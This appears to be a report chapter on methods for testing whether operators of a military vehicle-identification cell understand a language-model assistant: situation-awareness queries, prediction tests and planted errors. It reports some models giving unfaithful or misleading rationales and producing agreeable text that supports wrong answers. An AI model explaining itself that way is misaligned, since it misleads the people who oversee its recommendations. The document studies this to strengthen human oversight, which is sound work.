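Sanneman and Shah want testers to do a goal-directed task analysis here too, so that they ask only about the behaviour a person needs to know about for their job. In their example, an engineer looks after a rover on another planet and a scientist looks after its experiments, so the two need different information. They propose a test like SAGAT, with queries for the engineer about the battery's current level, the power needed to reach the next location, and whether enough will be left for the work there. These are sensible questions, but an engineer could answer all three without knowing why the rover chose that location. Anyone who copies the format has to make sure that the comprehension queries are about the system's reasons.

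Sanneman and Shah proposed the framework but did not run the test. They cite experiments in which Chen and colleagues used SAGAT-style questions. People in those experiments understood an automated agent and predicted its behavior better when its display showed more about its plans and reasoning.

Queries about the vehicles alone would miss some serious misunderstandings of the assistant. Suppose an operator believes that the assistant gives most weight to the drone image, when reruns show that it nearly always follows the patrol's text. On a quiet night she opens every image herself and answers every query about the vehicles correctly. On a busy night she opens none, and accepts "civilian" for a column that the image shows to be carrying rockets, because she thinks the assistant has already taken the image into account. Testers could have found her mistake on the quiet night, but only by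 asking about the assistant. They can ask about both the vehicles and the assistant in the same freeze, as long as they report the results separately.

### Leaving the screens on

The main alternative to SAGAT is the Situation Present Assessment Method, or SPAM, which Durso and colleagues introduced in 1995. The exercise keeps running and the screens stay on. A prompt signals that a question is waiting, the operator accepts it when she has time, and the question appears. Testers measure how long she takes to answer correctly.

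Keeping the display visible during questions lets researchers measure whether operators know where to look. An operator who cannot remember the age of the drone image but finds it in two seconds is in a much better position than one who searches for half a minute, but the two would score the same if the screen were blank. *Methods and Measures to Evaluate Technologies that Influence Aviator Decision Making* (Roth, Klein and colleagues, 2022), a review for the US Army, describes how researchers also use the delay before an operator accepts a question as a measure of workload, since a busy operator takes longer to say she is ready.

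Operators who can choose when to answer will tend to choose moments when little is happening. Testers may then get hardly any answers from the busiest minutes of the shift, when awareness is most likely to fail. Operators can also answer faster but less accurately, or the reverse. With a language-model assistant, the rationale is still on the screen during the questions, so an operator who has never read it can find the cited evidence in a few seconds, and might even ask the assistant where the trucks are going. Testers who use SPAM in the cell would have to decide whether that counts as awareness.

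Real-time probes also leave the exercise running, but testers ask each question straight away, without first sending a prompt that the operator can put off. They score the answer, the time it takes, or both. Testers can hide a probe in the scenario by having a colleague play an officer who radios the cell and asks which way the trucks are heading. The question sounds like ordinary radio traffic, so the operator may never realise it is a test.

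### Comparing the methods

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) is the largest comparison of these methods, covering 243 studies. Its main measure is sensitivity, here meaning the percentage of studies in which a method detected a difference the researchers had reason to expect, such as one between experts and novices or between two displays.

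| | SAGAT | SPAM | Real-time probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise during the question | Stopped | Running | Running |
| Screens | Blank | On | On |
| Operator can delay the question | No | Yes | No |
| Usual score | Correct answers | Time to a correct answer | Correct answers, time or both |
| Sensitivity | 94% | 64% | 73% |

SPAM also interfered with the work or raised workload in 6 of the 15 studies that checked. The 11 studies that checked SAGAT found no such effect. Endsley concluded that SAGAT and SPAM predict performance equally well but that SAGAT is the better measure overall.

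The 94 per cent comes from 64 selected studies that used SAGAT as Endsley intended, with freezes during the scenario, enough participants and a separate analysis of each level or query. Across all 152 SAGAT studies the figure was 85.5 per cent. Neither figure is the percentage of operators that SAGAT classifies correctly or the percentage of answers that are reliable.

Endsley devised SAGAT, so it matters whether others can confirm her results. In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (2020), Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, a group of army and university researchers, attacked her method, looking mainly at her finding that awareness predicts performance. She gave a paper full marks if at least one of its correlations between awareness and performance was statistically significant, however many were not. Bakdash and colleagues show that this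 standard is generous. With 24 participants and a true correlation of 0.29, both typical of these papers, a single test has a 41 per cent chance of reaching significance. If a paper reports three such tests, the chance that at least one reaches significance is 1 − (1 − 0.41)³, or about 79 per cent.

Endsley had also averaged only the correlations that were significant or nearly so. This excluded just over half of the 241 correlations in the 38 papers that Bakdash and colleagues could reanalyse. The remaining correlations averaged 0.46, compared with 0.29 for all reported correlations.

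They did not examine the sensitivity scores in detail, but note that Endsley used the same at-least-one rule for them. This rule affects the comparison between the methods because a study that compares two displays on ten separate queries has ten chances to find a difference, while a study that reports one average response time has only one. Even if the displays were equally good, the study with ten queries would have about a 40 per cent chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5 per cent threshold (1 − 0.95¹⁰), assuming the queries were independent. Analysing queries separately was also one of the conditions for entering the group that scored 94 per cent. Luck alone could hardly produce such a high figure, so SAGAT probably does detect real differences, but the counting rule may account for part of its 30-point lead over SPAM.

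### From awareness to good decisions

Bakdash's later and larger meta-analysis found an average correlation of 0.26 between awareness and performance, which suggests that the link is weak. At that correlation, if both scores follow a bell curve, about 58 of every 100 operators with above-average awareness would also perform above average, compared with 50 if there were no link. The paper concludes that training or displays that improve awareness may not meaningfully improve performance, and that the major theories of situation awareness may need revising.

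*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a newer meta-analysis, appears more favourable. It combined 265 effects from 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024, and found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. The disagreement may be partly about wording, since Bakdash and colleagues called a correlation of 0.29 a medium effect in their 2020 paper. Among the factors examined in the newer analysis, the type of task was most strongly associated with awareness, so a score of 70 per cent in a driving simulator cannot serve as a benchmark for people who identify trucks.

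In a review of reviews published the same year, Moens and colleagues counted 38 tools for measuring situation awareness. They sorted these into self-ratings, observer ratings, probes and physiological measures, and recommended SAGAT as current best practice. They acknowledge that all the evidence they found for its validity comes from two reviews by Endsley, although those cover more than 200 studies by many authors. They also note that researchers often validate other tools against SAGAT or the three-level model behind it, which somewhat favours SAGAT. In sport, one review found that SAGAT scores did not significantly predict performance, possibly because physical ability matters so much there.

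Given this evidence, SAGAT is a reasonable way to find out which facts the cell's operators lack, or whether they know more with one version of the assistant than with another. It predicts poorly which operator will make the best decisions, so a commander who wants to know that should measure the decisions themselves.

### Memory, interruption and cueing

Critics have long objected that questioning operators while their screens are blank tests memory. Endsley replies that operators could still report what they knew five or six minutes into a freeze, and her 2021 review found no support for a link between SAGAT scores and working memory. This is fairly convincing for fighter pilots, who have to keep the situation in mind because they cannot study a display during a fight. But an operator in the cell can reread a report whenever she likes and has no reason to memorise a ten-digit grid reference.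 The remedy is to ask only about what she needs to have in mind while deciding, and to limit questions about a rationale to the report that was open when the screens went blank.

The freeze might also disturb the work. Endsley tested this with six experienced former fighter pilots in a simulator. Each flew five missions knowing there would be no freeze, five in which a freeze was possible but never came, and five in which the simulation stopped for two minutes. The number of enemy aircraft they shot down was almost the same in all three conditions. They lost their own aircraft slightly more often when they expected a freeze that did not come, but the difference was not significant.

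The experiment had only six pilots, and the analysis treated their 90 missions as independent. It makes a large effect unlikely but is only weak evidence against a modest one. Bakdash and colleagues raise the same problem with the 11 studies in the 2021 review, since a nonsignificant result does not show that there was no effect. Endsley herself suggested a sensible precaution, running half of the exercises without any freezes and comparing performance. Participants in some studies have also complained about the disruption, and operators who resent a test may not try very hard at it.

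Even if performance stays the same, the questions may change what operators know. The psychologists Sarter and Woods argued in the 1990s that a query can make people recall things they would not otherwise have thought about, and can change how important those things seem. In the cell, an operator who had never wondered whether one of the trucks is different will probably open the drone image as soon as the screens come back on after being asked about it. Moens and colleagues consider this an open question, because the studies of intrusiveness measured performance and workload but not awareness.

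Endsley's defence against cueing is a large and varied pool of queries. If operators might be asked about anything they normally attend to, they gain nothing by concentrating on one part of the job. She warns against asking only about the feature under test, because operators then pay more attention to it, and this alone may explain an apparent improvement. The defence works less well for queries about the assistant, because testers can ask only a limited number of things about a recommendation and its rationale. After two freezes, operators will be reading rationales with unusual care. Testers can still look at the first freeze separately. If operators can name the cited evidence 40 per cent of the time at the first freeze and 80 per cent at the third, the 40 per cent is a better guide to an ordinary shift.

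### When the exercise cannot stop

Before the US armed forces field a new system, they usually run an operational test, in which ordinary units use the system in conditions as close to combat as testers can arrange. Freezing the test would destroy the realism it is meant to provide, and stopping a live operation could be dangerous. Green and colleagues therefore say query methods do not suit traditional operational testing, and suggest adding a small separate test.

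This can be done in a simulator session or in a simplified mission called an excursion, which lasts less than a day and involves some of the participants. The testers know the true situation throughout an excursion. For the cell, four operators might leave the main exercise for an afternoon and work through 40 prepared reports, with freezes for questions. The queries and scoring are the same as in SAGAT, so much of the evidence for SAGAT should carry over. The weakness is that what operators know during an afternoon session with prepared reports may differ from what they know in the tenth hour of a night shift.

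A cheaper variant is to show operators a recording of somebody else's shift and pause it to ask the questions. Researchers tried this with recordings from a nuclear power station, and Endsley cautioned that people who watch may not have the same awareness as people who do the work. *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* (Festa, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a later laboratory study that she co-authored, supports her concern. Participants scored only about half as well on SAGAT when they monitored automation as when they did the task themselves. If the cell's operators mostly watch the assistant work, a test in which they classify the reports by hand could badly overstate what they know on a normal night.

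Testers can also build the questions into the events of the exercise. Roth and colleagues recommend scenarios with surprises that force people to revise their understanding, and role-players whose questions get operators to say what they have noticed and what they expect. In Garland and Endsley's volume, the US Air Force researchers Bell and Waag describe a similar test of F-15 pilots. They had considered SAGAT but needed a method that would also work in real aircraft. In their simulated battles, enemy fighters would suddenly dive to break radar contact, and two retired fighter pilots judged how well each of 40 flight leaders coped. The judges' scores correlated at 0.56 with ratings the leaders had received from colleagues and superiors in their squadrons. That is a strong result for this field, but the scores and the ratings are both observers' opinions of a pilot, and neither measures what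 he knew when the radar lost contact.

Green and colleagues propose using the reports that units already send as another source of evidence. Commanders list the facts they most need about the enemy and the surroundings, called essential elements of information, and soldiers report on them during the mission. Testers who know the truth can work out how many of these facts a unit reported, how many of its answers were correct and how long they took. If the exercise contained 50 such facts and the cell reported on 40 of them, 34 correctly, its coverage would be 80 per cent and its accuracy 85 per cent. Testers don't have to pause the exercise to use this measure, and it suits the way headquarters work.

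Nobody has validated the measure either, and Green and colleagues ask readers to treat it as preliminary until somebody does. It calls for particular caution with a language-model assistant, because an operator can paste the assistant's summary into her report and, if the summary is accurate, score well without having read it. The score would then reflect what the cell and its software can deliver together, and could leave open what any person in the cell understood. The measure also doesn't test whether operators know how the assistant reached its answer. One partial check is to radio the operator a few minutes after she sends a report and ask her about it.

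Physiological measures are meant to track awareness without asking the operator questions. Eye tracking is the most common. It can show that an operator never looked at the drone image, and so almost certainly didn't notice the ambulance in it. Roth and colleagues caution that it cannot show whether someone who did look took the information in or understood it. Eye tracking results also don't consistently match SAGAT scores. Moens and colleagues cite a review in which only four of the ten studies that compared eye tracking with SAGAT or one of its variants found a significant correlation.

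Brain measurements have given mixed results. Festa and colleagues used electroencephalography (EEG) to record electrical activity in the brains of 29 people, and near-infrared light to measure blood oxygen in the brains of 24, while they did a computer task at three levels of difficulty and monitored automation. An EEG index of engagement predicted SAGAT scores even after the researchers allowed for workload, difficulty and performance. The near-infrared measure did not correlate with the scores. The researchers could also use EEG to identify whether people were doing the task or only monitoring it, with 76 per cent accuracy.

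This is promising, but it is one small laboratory study of a task much simpler than sorting conflicting reports about vehicles. EEG might one day warn a supervisor that an operator has stopped paying attention. It might also detect her surprise when a truck turns out to be an ambulance, which would suggest that she had not expected one. But it can't show what she believes, so an operator who is paying full attention and wrongly believes the ambulance is a rocket launcher could still produce an excellent reading.

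## Asking operators to predict what the system will say

In a prediction test, testers show the operator a case, ask what the assistant will recommend, and compare her answer with the actual recommendation. Researchers in explainable AI use the term simulatability for how well people can predict a given system's output. Testers score only whether the operator's prediction matches the recommendation, even when the recommendation is wrong. If the assistant is about to label an ambulance "military", then "military" is the correct prediction, even if the operator can see the red cross.

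Operators have time to answer perhaps one projection query about the assistant during a freeze, but they can answer dozens in a separate session, which is enough to distinguish knowledge from lucky guesses.

### Running the test

In the simplest version, forward prediction, the operator reads a report with its images, map and log, but without the assistant's recommendation or rationale. She writes down whether she expects the assistant to say "military" or "civilian", and how sure she is. The tester then reveals the recommendation before moving to the next report. Because she learns from each answer, her score on the first 20 reports better reflects what she knew beforehand, and any improvement by the last 20 shows how fast she is learning.

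To find out whether rationales help operators predict recommendations, testers use counterfactual cases, because a rationale usually gives away the recommendation it explains. An operator who reads that the even spacing "indicates a military column" already knows what the assistant recommended. Testers therefore show her the patrol's report of the four trucks, the recommendation "military", and the rationale citing the spacing, the missing headlights and the depot. Then they change the report so that the trucks have their lights on, and ask her what the assistant will recommend now. They have already run the assistant on the changed report, so they know the answer.

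Testers need a comparison group to tell how much of her success comes from the rationale. For each case, half of the operators see the original recommendation with its rationale and the other half see the recommendation alone, and the halves swap from case to case. The gain from the rationale is

gain = accuracy with rationale − accuracy without rationale

Suppose 12 operators each predict 40 changed cases, which makes 240 predictions under each condition. If 144 are right without the rationale (60 per cent) and 168 with it (70 per cent), the gain is 10 points. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the gain by the room there was for improvement:

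normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Here that is 0.10 ÷ 0.40, or 25 per cent. A negative value means that operators predicted worse after reading the rationale. When accuracy without the rationale is already near 100 per cent, the divisor is tiny and a few lucky guesses can change the result a lot, so testers should report both figures.

The changes need to be chosen carefully. Changing one detail at a time can miss how details work together, while random edits produce reports that no patrol would send. Some changes test knowledge that the explanation doesn't provide. In an example that Mayne and colleagues take from earlier work, a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and its explanation compares their weights. The reader must then predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. That depends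 on the weight the model assigns to a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't mention. Mayne and colleagues avoided invented cases by choosing pairs from real data that differed in at most two features. The cell could do the same by searching its log for pairs of reports that differ only in, say, the lights and the time of night.

Testers should also alter the cases so that the recommendation changes in about half of them. If it stays the same in 32 of 40 altered cases, an operator who always repeats the original recommendation scores 80 per cent.

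### Precision and generality

The usual measures for counterfactual tests of written explanations come from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023). In its main example, someone asks GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. The model answers yes and explains that Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answers that it is not hard to find there. The explanation is sensible, but it gives the reader a false idea of how GPT-4 will behave.

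To measure this, testers write a number of changed cases and set aside those for which the explanation gives no basis for a prediction. From the cases that remain they compute

simulation precision = correct predictions ÷ all predictions

simulation generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of cases

One measure of similarity is the share of words that two cases have in common. Suppose the assistant's rationale is that vehicles moving without lights near a depot are military. An operator can apply this to 12 of 20 changed reports, and the assistant behaves as she expects in 9 of those 12, so precision is 75 per cent. If the 12 reports have an average similarity of 0.7, generality is 0.3. A rationale about one depot would apply only to reports that closely resemble each other, so its generality would be lower. Precision leaves out the 8 reports to which she could not apply the rationale,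 so testers should give that number too.

People disagree about what an explanation lets them predict. Chen and colleagues reduced the disagreement by asking them whether the explanation logically implied an answer, using common sense to fill gaps. On yes/no questions, precision was about 80 per cent for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, compared with 50 per cent by chance. To check the method, they forced a model to justify the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83 to 38 per cent.

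They also had people rate how plausible the explanations were. The correlation between plausibility and precision was about 0.01, although different people's plausibility ratings correlated with each other at 0.39. The models are long out of date, but the result is a reason for testers not to use "I found the rationale convincing" as a shortcut.

### The solve-it-yourself trap

An operator can score well on a forward test without considering the assistant at all. Suppose the assistant is right on 90 of 100 reports. An expert on the district works out what each vehicle is and writes that down as her prediction. She matches the assistant on the 90 reports it gets right and misses the 10 it gets wrong, so she scores 90 per cent, even if she has never seen the assistant. A colleague who has studied the assistant for weeks foresees 5 of its 10 errors but wrongly expects an error on 5 other reports,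 so he also scores 90 per cent.

Testers can separate the two by using equal numbers of reports that the assistant gets right and wrong. With 50 of each, the expert still predicts all of the assistant's right answers and none of its errors, so she scores 50 per cent. If her colleague performs at the same rates as before, he predicts about 47 of the right answers and 25 of the errors, and scores about 72 per cent.

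Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) use this arithmetic to interpret scores in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. In a balanced set of 100 cases, the system gets 50 right and 50 wrong. Someone who predicts all 50 right answers must also predict 20 of the 50 wrong ones, or 40 per cent, to score 70. Anyone who misses some of the right answers must predict more of the wrong ones to reach the same score.

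The balanced set takes more work to prepare. If the assistant is wrong one time in ten, testers must run it on about 500 reports whose correct answers are known to collect 50 errors. They should not tell operators how many errors the set contains, or present the 72 per cent as the colleague's accuracy on a normal shift, which is still 90 per cent.

Balancing doesn't completely solve the problem, because people and machines often find the same cases hard. An operator who mistakes a covered farm trailer for a rocket launcher will predict the assistant's identical mistake without understanding the assistant. Something like this probably happened in an experiment by Poché and colleagues, in which language models predicted the output of other AI systems. Even when the predicting models were given only the task and the names of the categories, they scored above 70 per cent on several balanced sets,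 presumably because they made many of the same errors as the systems.

For each report, it helps if testers ask the operator what she thinks the vehicle is and then what the assistant will call it. If her two answers differ and the assistant makes the error she predicted, she has foreseen it. By this measure, the expert would foresee none of the 50 errors in the balanced set, and her colleague would foresee 25. The operator who mistook the trailer would get no credit, because she gave the same answer twice.

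### What people gained from reading rationales

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a counterfactual test with people. They used 50 items from StrategyQA, a collection of yes/no questions that require several facts, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Each item had seven changed versions, four written by language models and three made by set rules, such as adding a relevant fact or replacing "all" with "some". The 28 volunteers, mostly frequent users of language models, predicted GPT-4's answers to the changed questions, first without seeing its explanation of the original answer and then with it. They always had to choose yes or no.

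| How the question changed | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Rewritten by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Assumption reversed | 36% | 40% |
| Fact added | 76% | 82% |
| Key word replaced | 76% | 80% |
| Quantity word changed | 82% | 84% |
| All questions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The overall gain was 2 percentage points, or about 5 per cent of the possible improvement. That is 15 more correct predictions out of 700, with 100 questions of each of the seven types, and chance alone could easily produce it. But the volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. They were seeing the questions for the second time, which may have raised both their accuracy and their confidence.

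The paper concludes that explanations help people predict the model, but its human results support at most a small benefit. The rise in confidence is more worrying for a tester, because if the same happened in the cell, operators who read the rationales would feel much surer of how the assistant behaves but would predict it hardly any better.

The volunteers also wrote down how they had reached their predictions. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that applied directly to the changed question, but could mislead when they included a persuasive detail that didn't decide the answer. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean that the model would classify police work as dangerous. In the cell, mentioning the depot eleven kilometres away could mislead an operator in the same way if the depot didn't affect the recommendation.

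Making explanations more fluent doesn't seem to make a system easier to predict. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compared several kinds of explanation on 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages. A language model, GPT-5-mini, had to predict the answers of three small open models. A plain template naming the sentence that had most influenced the original answer raised its rate of exact predictions by 10 to 17 points. When another language model turned the selected evidence into a more fluent explanation, the gain was only about 2 points. Justifications that the models wrote after answering added about 3 or 4 points, and step-by-step reasoning added 18 to 24.

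Much of that last gain was not specific to the model. Reasoning written by Llama improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18. The reasoning mostly helped the predictor work out which answer the passage supported, and any competent model would tend to give that answer. This is the solve-it-yourself trap again, since a rationale that helps an operator identify the trucks will also help her predict any assistant that usually identifies them correctly.

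Mayne and colleagues tested for this by replacing each model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. For OpenAI's GPT-5 family, the normalised gain was 36 per cent with the models' own explanations and 32 per cent with the substitutes. The difference was smaller for the other four families. A tester in the cell could add a third condition, in which operators read a rationale that a colleague or another system wrote for the same recommendation. Only the extra gain from the assistant's own rationales, compared with these, would be evidence that operators had learned something specific to the assistant.

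### Why a rationale may not match the system's behaviour

A rationale is faithful if it accurately reflects how the system reached its output. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt that a language model's rationales are faithful. A model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no record of what happened inside it when it answered. Asking for an explanation may also change the answer. And models tend to produce coherent text that agrees with the user, even when that text supports a wrong answer.

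Mayne and colleagues are more optimistic, because the small advantage of a model's own explanations suggests that it has some knowledge of itself that an outside model lacks. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Five language models, some of which were among the 18, predicted what the tested models would say. Explanations improved the predictions for all 18 models, with normalised gains of 11 to 37 per cent.

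The average does not show how badly some explanations failed. Between 5 and 15 per cent were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the changed case wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although its explanation implied that it would continue.

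The gains also varied by subject, from 6 per cent on moral dilemmas to 43 per cent on diabetes, so a supplier's figure for medical questions does not show how well an assistant explains its judgments about vehicles. A good score on some other measure of faithfulness would not show this either. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reports that training models to do better on one such measure did not consistently improve their results on others.

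A prediction test reveals an unfaithful rationale when an operator relies on it and gets the next case wrong. Suppose the rationale for the four trucks emphasises that their headlights are off, although the assistant would label any evenly spaced column near that depot "military". The tester then changes the case so that the headlights are on. An operator who has read the rationale carefully predicts "civilian", but the assistant again recommends "military", so her prediction is wrong. An operator in the group that saw no rationale might have repeated "military" and been right.

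Her wrong answer is not evidence of careless reading. Before the test, the tester can ask two or three people who won't take part what each rationale implies for the changed case. A prediction then falls into one of four groups:

| | Assistant does what the rationale implies | Assistant does something else |
|---|---|---|
| Operator predicts what the rationale implies | She predicted correctly, perhaps thanks to the rationale | The rationale misled her |
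| Operator predicts something else | She missed or misread the rationale | She knew better than the rationale, or guessed |

If many cases fall in the top right, the assistant needs to be changed, or operators at least need a warning about its rationales. If most failures are in the bottom left, training might help. With only a single accuracy score, the commander would not know which of the two to pay for.

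### When the assistant's answers vary

A language model can give different answers to the same report, so even someone who understands the model perfectly can't predict every answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues caution against treating a single run's output as definitive. Testers should run every changed report perhaps ten times, with the same model version, settings and instructions that operators use at work.

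They can use these runs to work out the highest score anyone could expect. Suppose the assistant gives the same recommendation every time in 30 of 40 cases and splits seven to three in the other 10. Someone who always predicts the more common answer will be right on average in 30 × 1 + 10 × 0.7 = 37 cases, or 92.5 per cent. An operator who scores 74 per cent against single runs has therefore reached 80 per cent of that maximum.

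Mayne and colleagues calculated such a ceiling for two models by assuming a predictor that always gave the model's most likely answer. Qwen3-32B had a measured normalised gain of 36 per cent against a ceiling of 78 per cent, and gemma-3-27B-it had 35 per cent against a ceiling of 91 per cent. Random variation explained less than half of the shortfall from 100 per cent for Qwen3-32B and a much smaller share for gemma-3-27B-it.

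For a simple test, testers can use the most common recommendation as the correct answer and leave out cases that split almost evenly. But this doesn't measure whether an operator knows that the assistant's recommendations vary between runs on a certain kind of report, which is part of understanding it. To measure that, testers can ask her how many of ten runs will come out as "military". If she says nine and the true number is seven, her squared error is (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04. Her score is the average of these squared errors over all cases, and lower is better.

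Small changes in wording can also alter the output. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that models can be sensitive to spacing, capital letters and punctuation, even to the removal of a comma. So if a tester adds headlights to a report and the recommendation changes, the cause might be the change in wording rather than the headlights themselves. To check, testers can make edits that shouldn't matter, such as giving the patrol a different call sign, and count how often the recommendation changes. If it changes as often as it does when they add headlights, they have no grounds for marking an operator wrong for not predicting the headlights' effect.

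### Predicting longer text

Many assistants write summaries or advice rather than choosing a label, and nobody can predict such text word for word. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead breaks an explanation into separate pieces of information, called atomic units. Precision is the share of the expected units that appear in the new output. If the assistant explains that its summaries of a convoy always give the number of vehicles, their direction, the time, the source and any conflict between sources, and the next summary contains four of these five, precision is 80 per cent.

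Limpijankit and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 Turbo on news summaries and medical advice, with students judging the output. Precision was 0.81 to 0.89 for the summaries but only 0.51 to 0.59 for the advice. They suggest that advice depends more on the details of the case. For example, the model might tell someone with chest pain during exercise to warm up properly, but if they add that they have started taking a caffeine supplement, it may tell them to stop taking it.

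The high scores for summaries are less impressive than they look, because the researchers had instructed the model to explain its summaries in general terms, for example by saying that a summary should include the key event. Most readers would expect that without an explanation, and the study didn't measure what people could predict without one. The medical scores have another weakness, because the software that divided the explanations into units did so correctly only 57 per cent of the time.

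Chen and colleagues proposed a different approach that may be easier to run with operators. Testers show operators the real output among several fakes and ask which one the system wrote. With three fakes, a random guess is right 25 per cent of the time. The fakes have to differ from the real output on points that the rationale covers, for example by leaving out the conflict between sources. Otherwise, operators may recognise the real output by its style.

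### Language models as stand-ins for operators

Prediction tests take hours of skilled people's time, so researchers often use a language model to make the predictions instead. The evidence for this substitution is mixed. In an early study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with people on yes/no questions about as well as people agreed with one another (0.49 against 0.50 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance). But the model judges in the first study by Hong and Roth matched volunteers' predictions only about 60 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50 per cent. The tasks may explain the difference. Chen and colleagues asked what an explanation implied, a fairly narrow question of logic, while Hong and Roth's volunteers could use any hunch about how GPT-4 would answer.

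The model judges also gained far more from explanations than the volunteers did, by about 15 points for the stronger judge and 30 for the weaker one. Most of this gain came from the scoring, because the judges could decline to guess and Hong and Roth counted a refusal as a wrong answer. On one set of questions with changed quantity words, GPT-4's step-by-step explanations raised the share of questions the stronger judge answered from 39 to 66 per cent. Its overall accuracy rose from 33 to 56 per cent, but its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 84 to 85 per cent.

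Poché and colleagues asked their stand-ins to predict how other AI systems would classify texts, for example whether a film review was positive. They tested three families of explanation, and in most cases receiving one changed the stand-ins' predictions little. On one set of film reviews, the predictions matched the correct labels almost perfectly with or without an explanation, which suggests that the stand-ins were classifying the reviews themselves instead of predicting the other system's answers. Explicitly telling them to simulate the other system generally lowered their scores.

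One remedy is to hide the category names, so that a stand-in has to learn from examples and explanations what "Class 1" means, but this rewards explanations that merely reveal the names. Poché and colleagues tested a sham explanation that only gave away which real category each label stood for, and it beat every genuine method. In the cell, the same test could reward a rationale just for telling operators that "Category A" means military.

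They recommend including extra cases that the system gets wrong, adding a sham explanation of this kind as a baseline, using several stand-ins, and choosing tasks that the stand-ins can't easily solve. Their own stand-ins were small models of up to 15 billion parameters that did no step-by-step reasoning. Stronger models may follow explanations better, but they would also be better at solving the cases themselves.

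Stand-ins are still useful for preparing a test. They can check hundreds of changed reports overnight and flag any that are trivially easy, as well as rationales that plainly contradict the assistant's behaviour. Their scores can't replace the operators' scores, because a commander needs to know what the people on the night shift understand.

### What operators can learn and what they use

The main objection to prediction tests is that they make operators study rationales they might skip at work. In the second half of their experiment, Hong and Roth told volunteers to use the explanation and encouraged them to quote from it. Operators with a queue of reports have no such instructions. In the food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, prediction scores were equal even though people differed in how well they dealt with the AI's errors.

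People may also prefer other sources to the system's explanations. Sun summarises a study in which people checked an AI system's verdicts on factual claims and generally considered the evidence more reliable than anything else they had, including the system's explanations. An operator who goes straight to the drone image may be working sensibly, but testers then learn little about her from a gain measured with rationales.

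The objection is sound when operators pass the test, since a large gain shows only that they can learn from the rationales when they have to read them. It is much weaker when they fail, because operators who can't predict the assistant after studying its rationales are unlikely to learn more by skimming them on the job. The exception is a misleading rationale, which does more harm to operators who read it closely.

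It is also weak against a forward test that operators take without rationales after several weeks in the job. Nobody has asked them to study for the test, so whatever they know about the assistant comes from training and ordinary work. Testers can give this test first, then have operators study rationales and predict a fresh set of cases of similar difficulty. Both sets should be balanced between the assistant's right and wrong answers. Suppose the operators average 54 per cent on the first set. If they reach 75 on the second, they can learn how the assistant behaves but haven't done so at work, and more time with the rationales might help. If they reach only 56, studying the rationales does little for them. A group that scores 75 on the first set has already learned a good deal on the job.

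Even then, an operator may know that the assistant labels unlit columns "military" and not think of it when the next one appears. Testers can get closer to ordinary conditions by asking for predictions during a normal shift in an exercise. For one report in twenty, chosen at random, the panel withholds the recommendation until the operator enters what she expects it to be. Her prediction then reflects the knowledge and attention she has at that moment. This also makes her think about the report before she sees the recommendation, which she might not otherwise do, so testers should keep her decisions on those reports separate from the rest.

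## Planting errors and counting what operators catch

An operator who can predict every recommendation may still be unable to tell which ones are wrong. To measure how well operators spot errors, testers plant some in the assistant's output, mix the faulty cases with sound ones and count how many the operator catches. Waiting for the assistant's own mistakes would take much longer. If 2 per cent of its recommendations are wrong, operators would have to review about 2,000 to see 40 errors, and outside an exercise people might never find out which 40 were wrong.

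### Choosing and preparing the errors

Planted errors should resemble the ones the assistant really makes. Testers run it on old reports whose ground truth they know, sort its failures into types and copy each type. Four types matter in the identification cell, shown here for the patrol's report of the four trucks:

| Type of error | What testers plant | What the operator should object to |
|---|---|---|
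| Wrong fact | The rationale puts the depot one kilometre up the road, but the map shows eleven | The distance |
| Missing evidence | The rationale leaves out the drone image, which shows an ambulance | The omission |
| Right answer, wrong reason | The trucks are military and the assistant says so, but it cites a radio message that is not in the file | The radio message |
| Sound reasoning from a false report | The patrol's text names the wrong road, and the assistant's conclusion follows from it | The report, which conflicts with the log of earlier sightings |

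An operator who checks only the label will miss the radio message, because the label is right. Testers therefore ask operators to judge the recommendation and the rationale separately in each case.

Every planted error must be one that operators can find using material they can open. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors among a language model's scores for teaching videos, then asked 12 people with teaching experience to check the scores. They altered 34 scores but analysed only 26, dropping the others because the experts had no clear consensus on the right score or because catching the error took knowledge that the video didn't provide. In the cell, two experienced officers could look for the planted errors beforehand with no time limit, and testers could discard any error that neither found.

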